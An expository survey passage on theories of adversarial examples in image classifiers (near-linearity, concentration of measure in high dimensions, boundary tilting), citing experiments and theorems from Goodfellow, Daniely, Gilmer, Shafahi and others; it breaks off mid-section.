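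Scionis and colleagues propose an alternative to AutoAttack that combines minimum-norm attacks, including a version of Auto-PGD that adapts its budget. They start with an empty set and repeatedly add whichever attack, restart or target class brings the largest improvement per extra pass. Using up to 12,000 passes per image, they compared the resulting combinations with AutoAttack on 13 networks not used in the selection. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the new combination was at least as strong on all 13 and lowered measured accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points on average. Under ℓ∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points. The new combinations use only gradient-based attacks, so they may overestimate the robustness of a network whose gradients are uninformative. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

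They also object to testing at a single budget. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, so a tester can compute robust accuracy at every ε. The accuracy curves for two networks can cross, so their ranking can depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Rankings also depend on the norm. The network that came first under ℓ∞ landed in the bottom half under ℓ1 and ℓ2.

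## The view that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, which is enough to make them vulnerable when the input has hundreds or thousands of values. They took the success of FGSM as evidence, since the method treats a network as a weighted sum, yet one step of it made most networks of its time give wrong answers. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that tiny pockets of wrong answers lie close to almost every image, and the usual guess was that deep networks contain these pockets because they are so nonlinear.

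### Easy to train, easy to perturb

The argument starts from the units that engineers choose to build networks from. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. As long as the same units stay active, a ReLU network computes exactly a weighted sum of its input values plus a constant. Its slope changes only where a unit switches on or off. Maxout networks are also made of linear pieces. Older networks used sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, but engineers tuned them to operate mostly in the nearly straight middle.

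Designers made networks nearly linear so that they would be easier to train. Training adjusts the weights by following a gradient, and a unit on the flat part of its activation curve passes back almost no gradient. Nearly linear units pass back a strong, steady one. This gradient also reaches the input, where an attacker can use it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb.

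They thought deep networks could resist small perturbations. A network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, including one that stays flat around every training image. A linear score can't be flat around the training images and still give different images different values. Ordinary training doesn't require deep networks to resist small perturbations, though, because its loss depends only on the training images themselves.

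The success of FGSM fits this account, and so does an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. They moved an image of a 4 along its FGSM direction over a wide range of ε and plotted the ten logits, which rose and fell in conspicuously straight segments. Maxout networks are always piecewise linear, so the informative result is the length of the pieces.

### The control experiments

If near-linearity makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, changes that leave a network nearly linear should not protect it, and a strongly nonlinear model should behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested several models on MNIST using FGSM with ε = 0.25.

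| Model | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 91.1% | not reported |
| Generative model | 97.5% | not reported |
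| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Neither kind of training noise made much difference, because random changes mostly cancel. The twelve networks were averaged to test whether the errors come from peculiarities of individual networks, which averaging should reduce. Each network was trained from different random weights, with the training images in a different order. Averaging did not help, as the linear view predicts, because the average of twelve nearly linear functions is also nearly linear. Even when the perturbations were computed against only one network, the average of all twelve had an error rate of 87.9%.

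The generative model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, learns what digits look like as well as how to label them. It misclassified only 0.88% of clean images but nearly all of the altered ones, even though such a model might be expected to recognise that an altered image is not a real digit. Goodfellow and colleagues say that some other form of generative training might still help.

Of these models, only the radial basis function (RBF) network is strongly nonlinear. It compares an image with a template for each class and gives the class a high probability only if the image is close to the template. Moving far enough in any direction therefore lowers every probability, whereas a linear score keeps rising in the direction of its weights. The RBF network got more than half of the altered images wrong, but its confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to 1.2% on its mistakes, so a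 user could reject those answers. Confidence can be this low because the probabilities of the ten classes need not add up to 1. However, FGSM is the best attack only for a linear score, so an attack suited to RBF networks might do more damage.

The same contrast appeared on pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues drew 10,000 random inputs from a normal distribution and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%, while the linear classifier made errors on 59.8% and the RBF network on none. This fits the linear account, because a linear score becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the data.

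RBF networks generalise poorly, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper ones. Every version that was nonlinear enough to resist the perturbations still had a high error rate on the training set after training. This supports their claim that making networks easy to train conflicts with making them resistant, although the result may only reflect the training methods of 2014.

Most of these experiments rule out rival explanations without varying linearity. The comparison between the RBF network and a maxout network does vary it, but the two also differ in many other ways. A more direct attempt is *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which describes a way to alter training images so that a network learns little more than a linear rule from them, in order to make the images useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. Altering 10% of the training data made the network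 more vulnerable to FGSM, at every strength, than a network trained on a clean set of similar size. But the study measures linearity by how much damage FGSM does, so it assumes the link between linearity and vulnerability and can't test it independently.

### Networks with random weights

No one can yet describe mathematically what a large trained network computes. Networks with random weights are much easier to analyse, and training usually starts from one. A series of theorems since 2020 proves that most such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. In these theorems, the network outputs a single score whose sign is the label, and an adversarial example is an input for which a perturbation much shorter than the input flips that sign.

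A linear score with random weights shows where the vulnerability comes from. If the n input values have a typical size of 1, the input x has a length of about √n. If the weight vector w has a length of about 1, each weight is about 1/√n. The score w·x then adds up n contributions of size 1/√n with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. The ℓ2 margin is this total divided by the length of w, so it is also about 1. An attacker therefore needs to move x by only about ‖x‖/√n, or 0.26% of its length when n is 150,528. DeepFool's average perturbation for CaffeNet, a trained network, was 0.27% of the image's length. The estimate has the right order of magnitude, though such a close match may be partly luck.

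The theorems extend this to networks by proving that the gradient stays large, and in most cases nearly constant, well beyond a distance of 1 from x. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the earliest of them, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. If an attacker follows the gradient in very small steps, the output's sign flips within a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Few strongly active units switch off over such a short path, so the gradient can't vanish. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, so the vulnerability comes from the network rather than the data.

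Daniely and Schacham also ran a small test on networks of two to eight layers trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28, which makes ‖x‖/√n equal to 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, so the trained networks were slightly harder to fool than the simple estimate suggests.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that a single step is enough in two-layer networks with more hidden units than inputs. In their explanation for smooth units, the score and the gradient's length are both about 1, and the gradient changes by at most about 1/√n per unit of distance, again apart from logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore hardly changes over a step of length 1, so the network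 behaves like a linear function and the step flips the sign. The gradient changes substantially only over distances comparable to the length of x. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided the narrowest layer is not extremely narrow compared with the widest. They also found that the effect disappears in very deep networks. In a random ReLU network of suitable width with at least n³ layers, the score hardly varies between inputs of the same length, so it has the same sign for all of them. Such a network has no adversarial examples because it can't distinguish between classes at all.

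*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limits on width. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear along the gradient, the direction the attacker moves, rather than throughout a neighbourhood of x.

The existence of adversarial examples can also be proved without showing that the network is nearly linear. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, did this for random convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The proof uses a general fact about high-dimensional geometry, and it gives no method for finding the adversarial examples. The linear view explains both why adversarial examples are common and why a method as simple as FGSM finds them. For Montanari and Wu, the weakness of geometric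 arguments in general is that they can explain only the first.

### How the 2026 proof works

For convolutional networks, the link to gradients came with Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that one gradient step of fixed length flips the sign with a probability of at least 95%. Write f(x) for the score and ∇f(x) for its gradient. The proof establishes three bounds, in which a and C are positive constants that depend on the number of layers and the type of unit but not on n:

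- The score is at most a in absolute value.
- The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
- At every point within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most C/3.

Suppose the score is positive and the attacker moves along a path that always points against the current gradient. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient's length is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 everywhere, so the score falls by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance. A path of length 2a/C can't leave this region. By its end the score has fallen by at least

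(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

The score started at a or less, so it is now −a/3 or less and its sign has flipped. For example, if a = 3 and C = 1.5, the attacker moves a distance of 4. The gradient's length is at least 1 along the whole path, so the score falls by at least 4, from at most 3 to −1 or below.

A single step works for nearly the same reason. The attacker moves in the direction opposite to ∇f(x), for a distance of 2a divided by the length of ∇f(x). If the function were perfectly linear, this would lower the score by 2a, twice as much as necessary. The actual gradient may change direction or shrink along the way, but it changes by at most C/3, so the score still falls by at least two thirds of 2a, which is again 4a/3.

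The bound on the score holds because contributions with random signs largely cancel in every layer, as they do in a random weighted sum. The bound on the gradient holds because a random layer is unlikely to shorten a gradient by more than a constant factor, and a fixed number of constant factors multiply to another constant. This lower bound would shrink towards zero as layers were added, so the proof requires a fixed depth.

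The third bound takes the most work. Daniely and Mehalel show that the change in the gradient is at most a constant times the product of three quantities:

- the largest single entry in the gradients at any layer
- the most that any layer can stretch a vector
- the most that the slopes of the units can change nearby.

As the image gets larger, the gradient spreads over more values, so the largest entry goes to zero while the other two quantities stay bounded. The product therefore drops below C/3 for a large enough image. To limit the stretching, Daniely and Mehalel split the layer's input into spatial frequencies, which a convolutional layer never mixes, and bound each one separately. The limit on the slopes requires smooth units. The theorem excludes ReLUs because their slope jumps from 0 to 1, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result still holds for them.

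The distance 2a/C stays the same as n grows, while the length of x grows in proportion to √n if most of its values are not close to zero. The perturbation is therefore of order ‖x‖/√n. No general result could guarantee a much shorter perturbation, because even for a random linear score one that short is very unlikely to work.

The theorem describes scaling and guarantees nothing useful for images of realistic size. With the constants given in the proof, 2a/C is more than 14,000 even for a single convolutional layer, while an image with 150,528 values between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 388. Tighter constants might change that. The proof also requires that layers do not widen much from one to the next.

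### From random networks to trained ones

The more serious limit is that all these theorems are about untrained networks. A random network has no task, so flipping the sign of its output is not a mistake in the usual sense. Training could also make the score much larger compared with the gradient, or make the gradient less steady. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. The theorems on trained networks that Daniely lists are for networks with two layers. One of them, described by Montanari and Wu, proves that ReLU networks that classify all their training examples correctly are vulnerable if the number of examples is at most √n, which is only about 388 images for photographs of 150,528 values.

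The experimental evidence for this view is mixed. The theory in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) predicts that as a linear classifier becomes more overparameterised, it makes more errors under attack overall, but fewer under attacks that leave the true class unchanged. A trained two-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units showed the same two trends on the same artificial data. This is some evidence that conclusions about linear classifiers carry over to neural networks, though the network tested was small.

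*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that iterative attacks are harder for the linear view to explain. If a network were exactly linear within the perturbation budget, PGD could not improve on FGSM. It does, so the network must be somewhat nonlinear there. The linear view can still account for this in ordinary networks, because near-linearity explains why the first small step does so much damage and the remaining nonlinearity explains why later steps add to it.

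The view that networks are too linear can't explain the behavior of networks trained to withstand FGSM. Bubeck and colleagues note that these networks resist one-step attacks fairly well but remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Adversarial examples still lie close to the original inputs, but a straight step along the gradient often misses them. A network can therefore be vulnerable without being nearly linear over the whole perturbation budget.

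### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier can be linear without being vulnerable. They constructed two classes of 100-by-100-pixel images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated new images perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and nearly equal on the right.

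To change the label of a black image, an attacker has to brighten the right half. The image reaches the decision boundary when that half is mid-grey, and a person would also place the image halfway between the classes. When the classifier is as confident in the new label as it was in the old one, the right half is white and the image really belongs to the other class.

The formula for the ℓ∞ margin gives the same result. Let each of the 5,000 weights on the right be k and every other weight 0. The boundary lies where the right half averages 0.5, so a black image has a score of size 2,500k. The absolute weights add up to 5,000k, so the margin is 2,500k/5,000k = 0.5, and every pixel on the right must change by half its range. In the earlier example with 150,528 values, the score was 2.9 and the absolute weights added up to 1,505, which gives a margin of only 0.002.

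Aligned changes add up in both cases, but in the half-noise images the pixels' own contributions to the score also add up, so the attacker has a much larger score to overcome. Linearity determines how far a perturbation can move the score, but not how large the original score is. In a random network the score is small because the weights are unrelated to the input, and the bound a in Daniely and Mehalel's proof depends on this. Here training has aligned the weights with the difference between the classes, and the score is about 35 times the length of the gradient instead of about 1.

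Taken literally, the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples is therefore false, but a weaker claim is true. If a classifier spreads its weight over many values and its score is small compared with the sum of the absolute weights, linearity means that tiny changes can add up to an error and that an attacker can find them with one gradient. A defender of the linear view can also reply that the half-noise images, which Tanay and Griffin concede are very artificial, are unusually easy to classify because the feature that separates the classes appears at full strength in 5,000 pixels at once. A classifier of photographs has to combine many weak clues, some of which favour the wrong class, so its score may well be small compared with its weights. But linearity doesn't imply a small score, which has to come from the data or the training.

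Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the adversarial examples of linear classifiers are the same phenomenon as those of deep networks. The perturbations that turn MNIST 3s into 7s for a linear classifier are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues saw nothing in them related to the digits, but to Tanay and Griffin they look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. Deep networks, however, fail on photographs because of faint, fine-grained patterns that no one can interpret. Tanay and Griffin reject image size as an explanation for this difference. A photograph has nearly 200 times as many input values as an MNIST digit, so each can change less, but they argue that a larger image also produces a larger score.

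A variation on their own example weakens this second objection. They replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new images. With regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting individual training images too closely, the support vector machine kept nearly the same weights as before and had only very weak adversarial examples. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the noise. A barely visible, fine-grained perturbation, much like those that fool deep networks, could then change the label it gave an image. Both classifiers were linear and had 10,000 inputs, so neither linearity nor input dimension explains why only one was so fragile. To fit the noise images, the fragile classifier had to give weight to pixel patterns unrelated to the true class, which is the condition Petersen and Zech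 derived for a linear classifier to be vulnerable.

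## The view that high-dimensional space leaves errors close to every input

On the linear view, adversarial examples come from how a network computes its score. A second explanation requires almost no assumptions about the network. Every real classifier makes some errors, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small set of misclassified inputs can lie close to almost every input. If that holds for real data, better architectures can't remove adversarial examples unless they also remove nearly all errors.

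### Concentration of measure

The argument rests on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set that takes up a non-negligible share of the space, whatever the set's shape.

A sphere of radius 1 shows how this happens. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a single coordinate typically has a size of about 1/√n, or 0.0026 when n is 150,528. If one coordinate is the north–south axis, nearly all of the sphere lies very close to the equator, so more than 99.9% of it is in the southern hemisphere or within 0.01 of it. In three dimensions, the figure is 50.5%. By the isoperimetric inequality, any other set that covers half the sphere has at least as much of the sphere within a given distance of it as a hemisphere does.

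Images whose values run from 0 to 1 lie in a cube instead, and a similar inequality holds there. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) extends it to small sets to study targeted attacks. By the paper's formula, at least 95% of the cube lies within an ℓ2 distance of 2.5 of a set that takes up 0.1% of the cube. By comparison, two random points in a cube of 150,528 dimensions are typically about 158 apart.

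A random point in this cube looks like television static, but a classifier's users care about photographs. Most of the dispute over this view is about whether the geometry of the whole cube applies to the small part that contains real images.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from errors that anyone can observe without an attack. Take a correctly classified image, and add independent Gaussian noise of size σ to every value. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has a typical size of σ however many dimensions there are. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is then

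μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An error rate of 1% means that d = 2.33σ. The noise as a whole has a typical length of σ√n, which is 388σ for n = 150,528, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. For CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values and σ = 0.1, the two distances are 0.23 and 5.54. In three dimensions they would be 0.23 and 0.17, and nobody would find the nearby error surprising.

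Making the classifier more accurate moves the boundary only a little. The boundary is 3.09σ away at an error rate of 0.1%, 4.75σ at one error in a million, and about 6σ at one in a billion.

Deep networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula applies to them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction for most images. In one example, adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda made an ImageNet network classify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors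 were further away than the formula implies.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a small adversarial perturbation for each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long. The attack caused errors in two ImageNet networks on 94% and 97% of images, but the random perturbations caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images, so the networks would have seemed stable if tested with random noise alone.

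On CIFAR-10, in tests with two classes at a time, the random perturbations exposed about 41% of the vulnerable images. This is far more than a flat boundary would allow. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at a distance ε, a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ crosses it with a probability of at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

With δ = 10ε and n = 3,072, the chance per try is about one in 10 million, so 2,000 tries should find an error for at most 0.02% of images. Either the boundaries bend towards the image or the attack missed closer errors. Treating the boundary as flat gives roughly the right scale for the distances, but it is not exact.

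A theorem about Gaussian noise applies to any classifier, whether or not its boundary is flat. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, where μ is below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For an error rate of 1%, this distance is the same 2.33σ as for a flat boundary, which is the best case. But the theorem covers only the noisy copies and does not limit how far the clean image can be from an error. Suppose a classifier of images with 150,528 values misclassified exactly the points more than 389.6σ from the clean image. It would still get about 1% of the noisy copies wrong, because their distances from the clean image cluster around 388σ. Most noisy copies would be within 2σ of an error, even though the clean image would be 389.6σ from the nearest one.

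The first experiment showed that real networks are not built like that, but the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues is a partial exception. Adversarial training made it more robust to small perturbations without reducing its errors in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

For most networks, then, explaining why errors lie so close to inputs means explaining why networks make errors on noisy inputs at all. Those errors are hard to remove. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it labeled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

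### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task with a known right answer so that they could study the geometry without the complications of photographs. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

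They attacked it with a version of PGD that returns each point to its own sphere after every step, so the true class can't change and the altered point is as legitimate an input as the original. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

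Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the classifier's accuracy on that sphere. This distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole, but in high dimensions even a cap that covers a small fraction of the sphere reaches nearly to the equator. For n = 500, the formula gives an average distance of about 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, and only 0.23 at one error in 10 million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. In all of them the average distance was close to the theorem's upper limit, so the choice of architecture made little difference.

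One of the three designs shows how a network can be almost always right and still have errors nearby. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

The network makes no errors if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high and too low average out. An attacker shifts the point towards the directions with coefficients above 1 until the sum exceeds 1.

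When Gilmer and colleagues instead trained this network on a constant supply of new points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range and the network had no adversarial examples. High dimension can put even rare errors close to most inputs, but it doesn't force a network to make errors.

They also asked whether error rates explain the adversarial examples of real images, and found that they don't for MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and lies at one end of the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were at an average distance of only 1.3. Errors could be about five times further away at that accuracy, so something about the network or its training must put them closer.

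### When adversarial examples are inevitable

The spheres theorem needs the classifier to make mistakes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even classifiers that make none. It has two assumptions about a class of images in the cube:

- The images are spread out. No part of the cube contains them more than U times as densely as it would if they were uniform noise.
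- The classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to this class.

A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an input with another label, with a probability of at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

(Shafahi and colleagues printed 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct to π.)

The proof uses concentration of measure. The other labels take up at least half of the cube, so nearly every point is within ε of a point with one of those labels. The remaining points have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). They contain at most a fraction U exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class's images, and all its other images are vulnerable.

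If the class is as spread out as possible, U is 1, and the formula gives 99.3% for ε = 1. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 150,528 values changes each by about 0.0026, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

The theorem guarantees only that the label changes, not that the new label is wrong. If a perfect classifier changes its label, the true class has changed too, so the altered input isn't an adversarial example in the sense used here. In that case, the theorem shows that the classes themselves lie extremely close together, but photographs of cats and dogs don't appear that way to people.

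The high-dimensionality argument also guarantees very little for the ℓ∞ norm. For example, if a classifier looks only at whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change the label for only about 6% of uniform noise images. The attacker can change that pixel by at most 8/255, and changing the other pixels has no effect.

The guarantee depends mainly on the size of U. Shafahi and colleagues note that neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which makes U large, and that a large U can cancel the guarantee. They illustrate this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but the ℓ2 norms of the image and of the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier both grow by a factor of exactly b. The perturbation stays the same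 size relative to the image because U grows enough to offset the extra dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets of nearly equal dimension, CIFAR-10 with 3,072 values per image and enlarged MNIST with 3,136. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the data determine the limit on robustness, and that varied, complex images are harder to protect than simple ones.

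### Real images take up almost no volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a classifier is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size ε, at least one class must have nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions n, at least as fast as exp(−nε). This is because robust images lie at least ε inside the classifier's region for their class, and the inner part of a high-dimensional region contains almost none of its volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball by 1% in 150,528 dimensions leaves about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ of its volume.

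Pal and colleagues prove that robustness is possible if each class is concentrated in a region of tiny volume and rarely falls within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Tiny volume alone isn't enough, because two classes could share the same region. When both conditions hold, a classifier can give each region and its immediate surroundings a single label.

Pal and colleagues describe a sphere with two classes. One lies within 0.1 of a fixed point and grows denser without limit towards it, while the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. U is therefore infinite, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist. A flat boundary separates the classes robustly, since in high dimensions nearly all of the second class is about a quarter of the way round the sphere from the fixed point. Because people recognise natural images robustly, Pal and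 colleagues suspect that these images are also concentrated in small regions.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures, at sizes from 32 by 32 to 96 by 96 pixels. They drew the smallest box around all the images in each class, with sides along the directions in which the images vary, and computed the number λ for which the box's volume is exp(−λn). If λ were 0, the box would have the same volume as the whole cube.

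| Images | Average λ at 32 × 32 | Average λ at 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated | 1.28 | 2.70 |

The volumes shrink exponentially with n, and λ itself rises with resolution. A class confined to such a box must have U of at least exp(λn), so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is informative only if the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, that means changing each value by about 0.5, half its range. Successful attacks in the same study typically changed each value by 0.001 to 0.01, which is too little for the bound to be informative.

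The measurements are rough. A 96-by-96 image has 27,648 values, and a box needs more images than that to have any volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore generated at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. New photographs could fall outside the box, so the true volumes may be larger. But for the bound to apply to changes of 0.01 per value, λ would have to be below about 0.0003, thousands of times smaller than any value they measured.

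The reason that Shafahi and colleagues gave therefore doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable, but this doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists. Nobody has been able to check whether real classes are also far enough apart, and the same study found that attacks get easier as resolution rises.

### How much of the space a network gives to each class

Even if real images occupy almost no volume, the geometry might still matter through the regions that the network assigns to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of inputs that it assigns to the class with more than 90% probability. They argue that this set extends in so many directions that every image lies close to it.

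To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient of the class's probability until it passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

where λᵢ is now the variance of the samples along their i-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

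For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

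A simplified model links dimension to distance. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a cube with n. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is about

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6 to the squared distance. With n = 3,072 and radii chosen to match an ordinary network, the squared distance falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 for an ellipsoid of full dimension. That is still a distance of about 7. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7, so the model captures the trend without showing that imperceptible perturbations are enough.

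The study's best evidence is a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to above 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, reaching around 250 in the most robust networks, and the squared distance from random noise to the set rose from nearly zero to about 600. In the most robust networks, samples for a few classes with especially low dimension were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. This evidence is only correlational, because none of the networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension, and whatever made them robust may also have lowered it.

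A more basic objection is that a region's dimension doesn't determine its volume. A cube with sides of 0.1 extends equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072, but it takes up only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the full cube's volume. A set of thin threads could also pass close to every image and have almost no volume. The participation ratio doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't establish that the network assigns exponentially more inputs to a class than people do.

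The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human dimension estimate comes from photographs alone, whereas the network's estimate covers anything it accepts. People still recognise a cat under faint noise, and the set of all such noisy pictures also has full dimension.

The sampling method may account for much of the remaining gap. In an ordinary network, the search ends very close to the noise image where it began, so the samples keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise. Starting from plain coloured images could give a much lower figure. In the study's related check of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the inputs matched to gibberish had about the same dimension as those matched to "a photo of a bedroom". A high dimension is therefore weak evidence of how the network represents a particular class. The short distances are more direct evidence, but they only show that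 ordinary networks are easy to fool and don't explain why.

### Why the gradient finds the error

Concentration of measure can show that an error lies near an input, but not in which direction. It therefore can't explain why FGSM finds the error by computing one gradient.

Sutton and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of their model, the gradient points along the shortest route to the boundary. But that version assumes a flat boundary, so the result comes from linearity rather than high dimension, as in the theorems on random networks. If the same volume of errors were scattered in tiny pockets, they would be at least as close to a typical point on the sphere, but the gradient could be useless for finding them.

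The shape of the error region therefore matters as well as its size. Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of input space that each contained a clean image, an error found in random noise and an error found by PGD. In the clearest examples, the two errors belonged to one connected region with a nearly straight edge, and the PGD error differed from other errors in the region only by being closer to the clean image.

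## The view that the boundary lies close to the data in directions the data barely uses

Real images occupy a thin region of input space called the data manifold. Training examples constrain where the decision boundary runs inside this region, but hardly constrain it outside. A third explanation of adversarial examples is that the boundary can therefore pass very close to real images in directions in which they hardly vary, so an attacker can reach it with a short step in one of those directions.

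### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin developed this view for linear classifiers in 2016. Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is 1 for every input in class A and −1 for every input in class B, while x₂ varies only between −0.01 and 0.01 and is unrelated to the class. The classifier computes the score x₁ + t·x₂, where t is the weight on x₂, and assigns class A if the score is positive.

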